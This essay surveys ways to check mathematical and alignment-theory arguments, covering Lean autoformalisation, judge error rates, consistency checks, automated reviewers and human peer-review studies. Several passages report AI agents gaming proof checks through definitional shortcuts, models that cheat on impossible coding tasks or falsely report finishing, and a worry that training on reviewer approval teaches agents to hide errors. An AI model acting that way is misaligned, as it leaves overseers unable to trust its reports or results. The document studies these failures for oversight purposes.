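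Real translations fail in these ways too. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) describes a textbook exercise to show that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook implicitly assumes that the matrices have inverses, but an AI agent left this assumption out of its Lean translation. Lean's library assigns the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix that has none, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers scored the translation's faithfulness 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

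In another of their examples, a function has a logarithm exactly when it is never zero and sends every loop to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version of the second condition mentions the loop but never uses it. It requires only that some shrinkable loop exist at the same place, and a loop that stays at one point always qualifies. The second condition therefore adds nothing, and the statement implies that every analytic function without zeros has a logarithm, which is false for $g(z)=z$ on the plane without its origin.

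### How often translations go wrong

Mohammad and Sheikh report that 19% of the formal statements that one AI system produced for graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the originals. This figure deserves little weight. They attribute it to a pilot study, but the section they cite for the pilot describes a different data set. The abstract also gives a detection rate of 41.2% for type checking, but the results table gives 11.4%, and the benchmark's categories add up to 2,132 items, not the stated 2,183.

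Zhang and colleagues provide much better evidence. They took 227 statements from four university textbooks and asked AI systems to translate each into Lean without proving it. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. To test this rule, three people independently reviewed a random sample of another system's output. The rule's results matched the majority verdict in 54 of 59 cases.

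| Translator | Compiled | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 as an agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

(GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the two newer models.)

People reviewed all 67 of the GPT-5.2 agent's translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges. A majority of the reviewers confirmed 54 of these as real errors, so at least 27% of the agent's 198 compiling translations stated something other than the textbook's claim.

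Much of this came from letting the agent see Lean's error messages. When the agent had no other tools, the messages raised the number of compiling translations from 54 to 203 and the number of accepted ones from 45 to 127. But an agent that keeps editing until the errors stop will sometimes change the statement's meaning, and the number of translations that compiled but failed the faithfulness test also rose, from 9 to 76.

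The newer models do far better, even without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and found only 4 real errors. The overall error rate is unknown, because nobody rechecked the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training, and Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own work. Still, the drop in errors is large, and figures from the GPT-5.2 agent shouldn't be used to predict how often current models mistranslate a textbook theorem.

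Translating a whole book is harder than translating one statement, because later statements depend on earlier definitions. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks, producing 45,000 Lean declarations. According to Bastounis and colleagues, experienced Lean users soon objected. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements were done, and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results proved in the algebraic geometry folder were exactly those already in Lean's library. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems. These are two readers' reports on two of the books, so they don't show how common such problems are in the other 24.

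### Translators that repair what they are given

Those figures are about statements. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested whether translators are faithful to proofs. They made 2,637 small edits to competition and school-level problems with written solutions, such as changing one number, reversing one symbol, or deleting the justification for one step. Many edits made the proof wrong. If an edit introduced a wrong number, a faithful translation would keep it, while a translator writing its own proof would correct it.

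When Gui and colleagues changed a number or symbol in a proof, most of the seven systems restored the correct one in translation. Among outputs where one could tell, five of the systems kept only 6.3% of these changes on average. The other two, which were built specifically to translate proofs, kept more, with 41.8% for ProofBridge and 26.1% for ProofFlow. In one problem, "rewrite 4 as $2^2$" was changed to "rewrite 4 as $5^2$", and ProofBridge's translation still contained $2^2$. When the edit removed a justification, the systems usually invented a new one.

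Every system preserved edits to a theorem's statement more faithfully than edits to its proof. ProofBridge kept about 80% of the number and symbol edits to statements in the competition set. Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusual in that it mostly restored the original even when the edit was in the statement, perhaps because it recognised the problem.

The design is somewhat harsh on the translators. The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, but a false step can't compile unless the translator leaves its proof blank, so the instructions conflicted. Gui and colleagues suggest that prompts or training that reward keeping errors might help. Most of the systems were also small, and none is among the strongest models now. But GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, did the same thing when it repaired the bad factorisation. There is no obvious reason for stronger models to do this less, since a better prover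 can more easily replace a broken argument with a working one.

Silent repair is a serious obstacle to one attractive plan for automated alignment research, in which an AI translates each agent's written argument into Lean and people treat Lean's acceptance as a sign that the argument is sound. If the translator repairs the argument as it goes, acceptance is good evidence for the conclusion but almost no evidence that the original argument was sound. People should also trust an agent's unformalised reasoning less if its proofs need constant repair, and they can't do this if the repairs are hidden from them.

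### Shortcuts inside definitions

In all these cases the translator was presumably trying to help, but agents that get credit for accepted proofs have a reason to change the meaning on purpose. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a case from a 2026 paper by Davide Paglieri, Logan Cross and colleagues, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. In one group of research agents, Lean accepted submissions for 34 of 71 tasks (48%) that used a shortcut in a definition and contained no real proof.

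This kind of shortcut is hard to detect automatically because the proof is valid and uses no suspicious axioms, as when an agent defines every agent as corrigible. Gusev and Bernal Neira contrast this with a study by Bodla Krishna Vamshi and Haizhao Yang, in which an audit rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they used a placeholder instead of a proof. The two shares are similar, but a single command would have exposed the 19, while someone had to read the definitions to find the 34.

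This result shows that a count of accepted proofs can be wrong by half, which matters when a programme reports its progress that way. It comes from one swarm on one set of tasks, so it can't show how often agents cheat in general.

Honest human work contains similar defects. Gusev and Bernal Neira also describe *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit by Pawan Sasanka Ammanamanchi, Siddharth Bhat and Stella Biderman of the collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers. The audit found hundreds of defects that a machine could certify, including missing assumptions, wrong domains and vacuous statements. A prover can score points on a vacuous problem without doing any mathematics. Without the number of problems examined, this count doesn't give a defect rate. It also leaves out statements that are true and provable but about the wrong thing, because they have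 no formal defect for a machine to certify.

They also cite a case that is closer to how such a defect might enter alignment theory, from a formalisation in kinetic theory (the mathematics of large numbers of moving particles). The theorem was about all functions in a certain class, but the class as defined contained only the zero function. Lean accepted the statement, and a human reviewer noticed the problem.

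### Objections can be wrong too

The results for the newer models suggest that reviewers should not reject a translation whenever there is any doubt. GPT-5.2, the judge, rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The later review attributed 32 of these rejections to the judge's error alone, 11 to a defective textbook statement, and 7 to one or the other. The judge often objected to an equivalent but unusual way of writing the same thing, and it gave two practically identical translations scores of 10 and 2. For nine pairs of translations that it had graded differently, Lean proved that the two statements were equivalent, a result that doesn't depend on any reviewer's judgment.

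Zhang and colleagues explain this with standard probability. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unfaithful translations and wrongly rejects 10% of faithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, the judge rejects 270 of them and 70 of the faithful ones, so 79% of its objections are right. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of them and 99 of the faithful ones, so only 8% of its objections are right. As translators improve, an objection from the same judge is therefore less likely to be right.

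Wrongly rejecting a correct translation can also do damage. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, analyse systems that check a translation, revise it where a check fails, and check again. They prove that such a system can turn a correct translation into an incorrect one only if some check first wrongly rejects the correct one. If 60% of first drafts are correct and the checks wrongly reject a tenth of those, then at most 6% of all drafts can go from correct to incorrect. After a wrong rejection, the system may make a change that no check covers, a check may miss the new error, or the system may choose code that does better in Lean over code that means the right thing. Xu and colleagues saw this last failure in their experiments, where a rule that gave priority to Lean's result accepted changes of meaning that the judges had already flagged.

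So an objection to a formal statement also needs checking, as the one based on a missing overbar did. The best objections include something checkable, such as the zero matrix in the textbook exercise. Such checks can also show that a human consensus is wrong, as when Lean confirmed flaws in two translations that most reviewers had passed. In one of them, the agent had dropped the condition $a\leq b$, without which the statement is false.

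### When the text doesn't say enough

Some disagreements about faithfulness have no right answer, because the written statement can be read in more than one way. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a linear algebra textbook that uses $\mathbf{F}$ for either the real or the complex numbers. A widely used benchmark translated one of the textbook's theorems for the complex numbers only. Experts accepted that translation before other experts corrected it. Readers can't spot the mistake from the theorem alone, because the textbook defines $\mathbf{F}$ on an earlier page.

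Feng and colleagues built a test for this problem. Experts annotated 460 pairs of written and formal statements, supplying the surrounding definitions and marking which phrase corresponds to which piece of code and whether the two agree. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of eight models on defects, reached an average accuracy of 93.1% on the overall verdict across faithful and unfaithful items. But it located every defect in only 34.3% of the defective items, and in 4.5% of those with two or more. The gap exaggerates the weakness a little, because a model that lumps two defects into one loses credit. The overall verdict is what matters for deciding whether to accept a translation. The same model's list of defects is a poor guide to repair, and whoever fixes the listed ones should check the whole statement again.

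The more worrying result came when the researchers withheld the context. In 85 cases this left the question open, because the translation was faithful under one reasonable reading and unfaithful under another. GPT-6 Astra classified only 28.2% of these as undecidable. In the rest it gave a definite verdict, in effect choosing a reading without saying so. Once each reading was spelled out, it judged both versions correctly 96.9% of the time, so the model can make the comparison but seldom detects that it lacks necessary context.

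This problem is smallest in textbook mathematics, where the missing definition is usually on an earlier page and someone can supply it. In alignment theory, the definition may never have been written. If a paper proves that a training method removes "deceptive" answers without saying whether "deceptive" means false or misleading, a translator has to pick a meaning before it can write any Lean. A reviewing model will then probably judge the result against whichever meaning it picked itself. Asking the translator to list every reading it considered, and the reviewer to judge each one separately, would use what these models already do well. Only the paper's author can say which reading was intended, and if the author is another AI agent, it may never have chosen one.

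## Consistency checks short of full formalisation

Much of alignment theory hasn't been formalised in Lean, because its definitions are unsettled or nobody has had time. A reviewer can still run consistency checks, which are tests that any correct formalism must pass. Most take minutes and need only the paper.

The table lists eight checks, ordered roughly from least to most work. The last column gives each check's result for the alignment score, which correlates the human's reward with "the reward the policy optimises". As before, the human values the three actions at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy picks the first.

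| Test | Failure it mainly catches | Result for the alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| List every symbol with its type and the place that defines it | Undefined, unstable | $R_\pi$ has a type, but its only definition is a phrase beginning with "the" |
| Check the units | False | Passes, because the units cancel |
| Find an example and a non-example of each definition | Vacuous, unstable | Both $R_H$ and (1, 0, 0.99) are examples of "the" reward |
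| Try trivial and extreme cases | Undefined, false | A constant reward gives 0/0 |
| Put in random numbers | False | About one in five random rewards that fit the choice gives a negative score |
| Search for a counterexample to a claim | False | A claim that the score is never negative fails at (1, 0, 1), which scores −0.42 |
| Vary each arbitrary choice | Unstable | Swapping $R_H$ for (1, 0, 0.99) moves the score from 1 to −0.41 |
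| Have several model runs derive the result separately | False, unstable | Runs may disagree, or may all assume $R_H$ and agree on 1 |

None of these tests catches irrelevance.

### Where the simple tests work and fail

The alignment score looks stable in the trivial case of two actions, because every reward that makes the chosen action strictly better has a correlation of exactly 1 with the human's reward if the human agrees with the choice, and −1 if the human doesn't. Rewards can rank the rejected actions differently only when there are at least three actions, so a reviewer who checked only the two-action case would miss the instability.

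Unit checks apply to rewards as well as physical quantities, because the scale of a reward is arbitrary. Developers often train a model to maximise its expected reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour. The penalty is a pure number, so $\beta$ must have the same units as the reward. If someone multiplies every reward by 100 and leaves $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty becomes a hundred times weaker relative to the reward. A paper that compares several reward models "at the same $\beta$" therefore needs to show that their rewards share a scale. Checking units can't reveal a wrong sign or a missing factor of 2, since neither changes the units.

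Testing at random values is a very good way to refute false equations. Two different polynomials in one variable agree at only finitely many points, so a false identity between them will almost certainly fail at the first random value. False inequalities are harder to catch. Suppose a paper claims that the alignment score never falls below −0.4. If we draw rewards $(1, u, v)$ with $u$ and $v$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 1.2% of draws are counterexamples. Ten draws have an 11% chance of including one, and 300 draws have a 97% chance. A search that keeps adjusting the reward to lower the score finds a counterexample much faster.

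It is also easy to vary one arbitrary choice and overlook another. Suppose everyone agrees that the policy's reward is (1, 0, 0.99), which gives a score of −0.41. If the first action is then listed as two actions, pressing a button with the left hand and pressing it with the right, each with the original rewards, nothing of substance has changed. But the score rises to −0.23, because correlation gives every listed action equal weight. A repair that settles which reward the policy has would still leave the score dependent on how the actions are listed.

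*To Err Is Human* describes a published error that a similar test would expose. A 2021 paper on neural networks that take graphs as input described one that summarises a graph by pooling the values at the graph's final nodes. Its proof assumed that two graphs with the same summary must have the same final nodes. But renaming the nodes changes which nodes are final without changing the pooled values, so this step is invalid.

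A claim can pass every test in the table and still be false. One example is the claim that $n^{17}+9$ and $(n+1)^{17}+9$ never have a common factor above 1, for any positive whole number $n$. Every symbol has a clear meaning, the small cases hold because the smallest counterexample has 52 digits, and random values of $n$ will practically never refute it.

### Software that checks notation and equations

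Some tools now run these tests automatically. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that write papers and check each other's drafts. When the agents revised one draft, "noise rate" became "flip rate" in four sections, and an automatic notation check flagged the change. The two phrases may have meant the same thing, but a reader couldn't have been sure. Over five runs, the system's checks stopped 85 errors, and three of the checks raised a total of eight false alarms. Many of the 85 errors didn't involve meaning, such as tables too wide for their column.

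Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, built a more mathematical tool called Skepthical. One model extracts a paper's central equations and writes a plan for checking each. A model from another company checks that the resulting code matches the paper. It also compares any equation stated without derivation with the standard form, because a flawless derivation can start from the wrong equation. Computer algebra then tests the equations, evaluating those with free symbols at ten random points, and another program checks the units where they matter.

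The team tested this by planting known defects, called seeded errors, in 15 astrophysics preprints and 15 machine learning preprints to see how many a reviewer would catch. The 87 mathematical errors ranged from a flipped sign on a minor term to an equation whose units made no sense.

| Reviewer | Found, astrophysics | Found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 73.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 75.6% | 91.1% |
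| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 55.0% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools, detailed prompt | 71.4% | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools, one-sentence prompt | 19.0% | 24.4% |

Tools helped Claude on the astrophysics papers, which have more equations, but GPT-5.5 without tools did at least as well as Skepthical. The last two rows differ only in the prompt. In the astrophysics runs, Claude wrote 21 scripts to check papers when given detailed instructions and none when given a one-sentence request, although the same software was available both times. So giving an AI reviewer a computer algebra system isn't enough, and someone also has to make sure the reviewer uses it.

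Mathematical objections were also the least reliable kind. On the unaltered papers, 30% of the leading systems' mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of their general objections. These figures warrant some caution because Skepthical's mathematics module classified which mathematical objections were false, including its own.

### Contradictions within a paper

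Another kind of check compares statements from different parts of a paper. It needs no mathematics and can expose a definition that changes partway through.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 AI conference papers. A model mapped each paper's claims and the evidence for them so that the team could plant contradictions at different distances from a main claim. Their review system, running on Claude Sonnet 4, caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims in at least one of four reviews, and fewer of those further away.

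The same system did much worse on real errors. On papers that authors had withdrawn from a preprint server, it identified the stated error in 16% of cases, or 26% counting similar complaints. Some of this gap is due to vague withdrawal notices. In one case, the authors wrote only that Lemma 9 has a flaw, and a review that called the proof of Lemma 9 unconvincing didn't count as an exact match. Most of the withdrawn papers were also in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning. Planted contradictions are probably also easier to spot, since human raters found that 34% of a sample of them didn't fit the surrounding sentences. Detection rates for planted errors are therefore likely to overstate how well a reviewer finds real ones.

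Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that models mostly missed contradictions that a human had noticed in biomedical papers. No model noticed that one paper was inconsistent about which mice were used. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake, flagging some subgroup figures as inconsistent when its own response showed that they added up.

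Real inconsistencies are often harmless. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), which collects 384 of them from 353 papers at ICLR, an AI conference, has a small inconsistency of its own. It gives 29 papers as 7.6% of the total, which is right for 384 but not for 353. Hossain, Mokarrama and Alhoori, in *Quantifying Contextual Hallucinations in NLP Research Papers*, report that inconsistencies between abstracts and later paragraphs became more common from 2020 to 2024. But they trained their detectors partly on paragraphs with irrelevant sentences inserted, so their results provide little evidence about shifting definitions.

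### Pseudo-formalisation

Long proofs are hard to check partly because a reader has to remember assumptions from many pages earlier. Lean avoids this by stating every assumption where it applies. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, try to get the same benefit in ordinary language. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. Its instructions are to keep any mistakes. A further check compares the rewrite with the original and sends back anything that differs.
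2. A verifier looks at one module at a time, along with the statements of any results the module uses. It assumes those results are true but has to check that they apply.
3. A calibrator compares each objection with the original proof and discards those that come only from the rewriting.
4. The process runs several times, and an objection from any run counts.

In one success, the verifier caught a mistake in an AI solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution proved that a certain set can't contain both $d$ and $-d$, but later used this as if it had proved that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The verifier caught the mistake after the rewrite put the two statements side by side in one module.

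The team compared pseudo-formalisation with asking the same model to grade the original proof directly. On the 200 competition-level solutions in Hard2Verify, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but pseudo-formalisation flagged 28% fewer correct steps per solution.

Errors in research papers were much harder to find. The team collected papers whose authors had later corrected a theorem, lemma or proposition, and gave the verifier the uncorrected versions. Pseudo-formalisation found more of the known errors than direct grading, but each approach still missed roughly 40% of them after eight runs. The team's own description of this data set shows how easily contradictions slip through, since the main text describes 100 papers from 2023 to 2025, while an appendix describes 35 from the first seven months of 2025.

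The most informative test used 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof's second batch, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, a single run of pseudo-formalisation found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections were right. Direct grading found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections were right. The difference is only about three errors. The test also included only proofs on which the referees agreed, so it leaves out disputed cases, which are probably harder.

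The instructions for this test covered more of the five failures. The verifier had to check that every object was well-defined, look up cited definitions and try to find counterexamples. A preliminary step compared the theorem with the assigned problem to catch proofs of a different statement. Alignment theory needs these checks most, but the results don't show how much each contributed.

The team also tested the method on Hard2Verify with parts removed to see which ones mattered. Without the calibrator's judgement of each objection, the method did worse than direct grading. Removing the faithfulness check made it only slightly worse and cut the cost by about a quarter.

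### FaithSieve

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) goes further and sends individual steps of a written proof to Lean. Working on one step at a time leaves less room for silent repair.

FaithSieve splits the proof into small steps and records the facts available and the goal at each one. Lean is slow, so a model rates how suspicious each step looks. The system then audits the earliest suspicious step and up to six before it. It turns each of these steps into one or more obligations, which are claims that must hold if the step is valid. If a step both introduces a fact and uses it to simplify the goal, the system makes these separate obligations so that the proof can't rely on the fact before it has been checked.

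A calculator handles obligations that are pure arithmetic. For the rest, a model writes a Lean statement, and a faithfulness gate compares it with the original claim using the score

$$S=\sqrt{S_{\text{premises}}\cdot S_{\text{conclusion}}}\cdot S_{\text{overall}}$$

Each part runs from 0 to 1. A statement that keeps every premise but badly distorts the conclusion might get 1 for the premises and 0.25 for the conclusion. With an overall rating of 0.8, its score would be 0.4. The system tries to revise statements that score too low, and ignores Lean's result for any that never pass. If a statement passes, Lean has ten minutes to prove it or, when the step looks wrong, to prove its negation. If time runs out, the result counts as inconclusive.

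One proof included an incorrect expression of $X^2+7$ as a sum of four squares, $(X^2+2)^2+(-1)^2+(-1)^2+(-1)^2$. FaithSieve proved in Lean that the two are not equal. Substituting $X=1$ would have been a much simpler way to show this, since it gives 8 for the first and 12 for the second.

Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on proofs that GPT-4o, an older model, wrote for 350 olympiad-style and 200 university-level problems. Doctoral students in mathematics had marked the first error in each flawed proof. FaithSieve used GPT-5.4, and the baseline was the same model reading the whole proof once.

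| Problems and method | Correct proofs flagged | Flawed proofs accepted | Exactly right, including the place of the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, GPT-5.4 alone | 33 of 153 | 8 of 197 | 72.3% |
| Olympiad, FaithSieve | 14 of 153 | 8 of 197 | 81.4% |
| University, GPT-5.4 alone | 22 of 130 | 4 of 70 | 75.0% |
| University, FaithSieve | 9 of 130 | 6 of 70 | 84.5% |

FaithSieve's main benefit was raising fewer than half as many false alarms, which saves reviewers a lot of time. But it didn't reduce the number of flawed proofs that got through, which matters more for a safety assessment. It also used about 137 times as many tokens as a single reading.

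The gate helps, but it misses many unfaithful statements. When Wang and colleagues loosened it, accuracy on the olympiad problems fell to 70.9%, slightly below GPT-5.4 alone, so the added Lean results did more harm than good. Experts who reviewed 135 formal statements found 20 unfaithful ones, of which the gate had accepted 13. Six of those 13 were vacuous or trivial. Splitting a proof into steps can also distort it. In a sample of 50 proofs, 43 kept their original first error, or remained free of errors, after splitting.

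Both systems were tested on mathematics whose terms have settled definitions. FaithSieve also needs Lean to have the relevant definitions, so it would be hard to use on a paper that introduces its own notion of agency. Pseudo-formalisation could at least spell out that notion in every module that uses it, so a reader could see whether the wording changes.

### When repeated runs agree

Running a checker many times is an easy way to use more computing power, but agreement between the runs is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

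Suppose each run catches 60% of errors. If the runs were independent, three of them would all miss an error 6.4% of the time, since $0.4^3=0.064$. But suppose the model can never detect 30% of errors, and each run independently catches six in seven of the others. A single run still catches 60%, so its catch rate can't distinguish this case from the first. Three runs together, however, miss just over 30% of errors, and no number of extra runs will bring that below 30%.

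Wang and colleagues' results are closer to the second. They had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, look for the first error in 200 reasoning problems, and took 241 votes on each. A single vote was right 51.6% of the time, and the most popular answer was right 51.0% of the time. All 241 votes were identical on 90 problems. The most popular answer was wrong on 98 problems, and on 54 of those the right answer never came up. FaithSieve, using the same model and about as many tokens, got 61.0% right. Stronger models have fewer problems on which the right answer never comes up, but five votes from GPT-5.4 on the university problems raised its accuracy only from 75% to 76%.

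Counting an objection from any run, as pseudo-formalisation does, is better for finding errors that a model notices only sometimes, but it also produces more false alarms. If each run has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging a correct proof, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight runs will flag it.

Agreement between runs shows that a result isn't a fluke of one run. The evidence is stronger if the runs use different methods, such as algebra in one and code in another, and neither is given the author's answer. Using models from different companies should help too, although they are trained on much of the same text and may make some of the same mistakes.

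When a reviewer checks a new definition with several runs, disagreement between the runs is more informative than agreement. If they compute different alignment scores for the three-action choice, they have probably found the instability. If they all answer 1, they may have assumed the same reward. Asking each run for a second reward that fits the choice equally well would be a better use of the computing time.

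## Whether human reviewers notice

Every check so far needs a person to read a definition, judge an objection or decide whether a theorem matters. In experiments, journal reviewers reported only a minority of the errors that researchers had planted, and a meaningless equation impressed many readers. Few of these reviewers and readers were mathematicians, though, and experts who read AI-written proofs have done better.

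### A meaningless equation

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees through an online labour market. They read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food-sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen half of the participants saw an extra sentence at the end of the first abstract, and the other half saw the same sentence at the end of the second.

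The sentence presented an equation as a mathematical model of "sequential effects." Eriksson had adapted the equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for. Participants still rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher on average.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
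|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The effect is modest, since the difference between a person's two ratings had a standard deviation of 21 points. It was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. For the mathematics and science group, the data are consistent with a true effect anywhere between about −6 and 3 points, so a large effect is unlikely. Only 16 people had medical degrees, which is too few to say much about medicine.

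Eriksson warns that something other than mathematical training could explain the difference between fields. But a related study by Weisberg and colleagues suggests that expertise matters. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological phenomena made them more satisfying to non-experts, but not to neuroscientists.

Participants spent about five minutes on the whole task, earned $0.50, and were not told to check the equation, so the experiment measured how notation affects first impressions. First impressions are still relevant to safety assessments, because the person who decides whether to release a model may have a degree in law or business and may read only the summary.

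### Planted errors in medical papers

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in papers. Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking the reviewers to sign their reports changed this average.

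Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. All the reviewers received the same three papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. They found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper. Two of the three groups then had some training, but the averages for the second and third papers were only 2.71 and 3.0.

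The estimate that reviewers miss about 70% of major errors may overstate how many they are unable to find, because seeded-error trials count a reviewer who sensibly stops after three fatal flaws as having missed the rest. A letter to Times Higher Education describes such a case. Its writer had unknowingly reviewed one of the BMJ's doctored papers, listed three fatal flaws, said the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look for more flaws if the editors wanted.

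Stopping early makes the averages exaggerate how much reviewers overlook, but Schroter and colleagues' results limit how much it can explain. Reviewers who didn't recommend rejection had no such reason to stop early, yet they found fewer errors than those who did. The error reviewers caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

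None of this gives a miss rate for mathematics. The planted errors were about how to run a medical study. Readers can't always settle such questions from the page, but with enough time and training they can check a step in a proof.

### What acceptance by a journal means

In 2012 the journal Advances in Pure Mathematics accepted a paper randomly generated by Mathgen, a program that strings together professional-looking but meaningless definitions, theorems, proofs and references. According to Harvey Mudd College's *Alumnus Spoofs Math Journal With Computer-Generated Paper* (2012), Mathgen's developer, Nate Eldredge, chose the journal by looking through a spam folder for the one with the most impressive title. The case shows that some journals will accept meaningless papers, but it is poor evidence about whether mathematicians who actually read such a paper would notice.

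Referees at respectable journals read papers, but they check less than outsiders tend to assume. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reviews how mathematicians have come to accept proofs, and cites interviews with editors of leading journals. The interviews show that referees usually judge a paper's importance first. They check correctness later, which takes a long time and doesn't guarantee that the paper is right. Sometimes the check works very well, as when Nick Katz's questions exposed a gap in Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But Vladimir Voevodsky, one of the most respected mathematicians of the period, discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his own papers was false. He explained that nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail.

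### Experts reading AI-written proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains more than 5,000 proofs written by language models and graded by human judges. The judges passed 43% of them, according to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025). In a comparison of graders on part of the collection, humans gave the right verdict 90.4% of the time (±2.6 points).

This is far better than the medical trials, but one wrong verdict in ten still matters when many of the proofs are incorrect. Suppose the judges make mistakes equally often on correct and incorrect proofs. Of 1,000 proofs, 430 are correct and 570 are not. The judges would accept about 389 of the correct ones and 55 of the incorrect ones, so about 12% of the proofs they accept would be wrong.

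Experts also disagree with one another. *GTBench* (2026) reports moderate agreement between human experts on AI answers to graduate-level graph theory problems. In most cases, however, at least two experts independently named the same type of failure. Expert annotators also passed some of the invalid solutions in Hard2Verify.

All of these proofs came from AI systems, so the results can't show whether an AI's errors are harder to notice than a person's. The terms were also well-defined, so the graders rarely had to ask whether a definition made sense.

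### Training for approval

Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in automated alignment research will be harder to spot than errors in human research. They give five reasons: training rewards work that looks right to people, agents make unfamiliar mistakes, their papers share the same weaknesses, there will be far more papers, and people may be unable to follow some of the arguments.

Training an agent on reviewers' verdicts can leave mostly the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose the agent's papers contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 70. If training removes nine-tenths of the noticeable errors and none of the others, 7 noticeable and 30 unnoticeable errors remain. Reviewers would then catch 19% of the errors, down from 70% before training.

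Reviewers missed 30 errors before the training and still miss 30, so nobody is worse off unless fewer objections make people overconfident. The serious danger is that training teaches the agent to hide errors it can't fix. If the agent only disguised 30 of the 63 errors that seemed to disappear, reviewers would now miss 60.

Some evidence suggests that models present failure as success. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. In mathematics, *IMProofBench* (2025) found that models almost never declined to attempt a problem and offered convincing but incorrect proofs when they were stuck. But people caught and counted all of these failures, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

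An AI can also learn mathematics from proofs that a proof assistant checks, so its reward depends more on correctness than on anyone's approval. This is a good reason to expect fewer disguised errors in proofs of fixed statements, but it doesn't help with new definitions, which no program can judge this way.

### Unfamiliar mistakes and the smell of a proof

Experienced mathematicians often form an opinion of a proof before checking its steps. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, call this impression the proof's "smell". People with poor intuition tend to write proofs with enough superficial problems to make a reader suspicious. A good proof usually makes clear which part is difficult and which parts are routine. A wrong sign in the middle is more likely to be repairable if the proof has a clear strategy.

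AI-written mathematics can look flawless and still contain an elementary mistake, such as Klowden and Tao's example of the assertion that all odd numbers are prime. Readers then lose the usual warnings that a proof is bad. Klowden and Tao also worry about "odorless" proofs, which an AI trained only for formal correctness might produce. Such a proof could be entirely correct but less useful, because it would give the reader little sense of why the result holds.

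*Large Language Models in Math* (Pixton, 2025) gives a real example of an unfamiliar mistake. A model split a proof into two cases, $n$ odd and $n$ even. In the even case it wrote "Since n/2 is odd", which is true when $n$ is 2, 6 or 10 but false when $n$ is 4, 8 or 12, so the proof covered only half of the even numbers. Pixton writes that a human proof usually has a few places where an error is likely, and the reader can see where they are, whereas in an AI proof the reader has to suspect every line.

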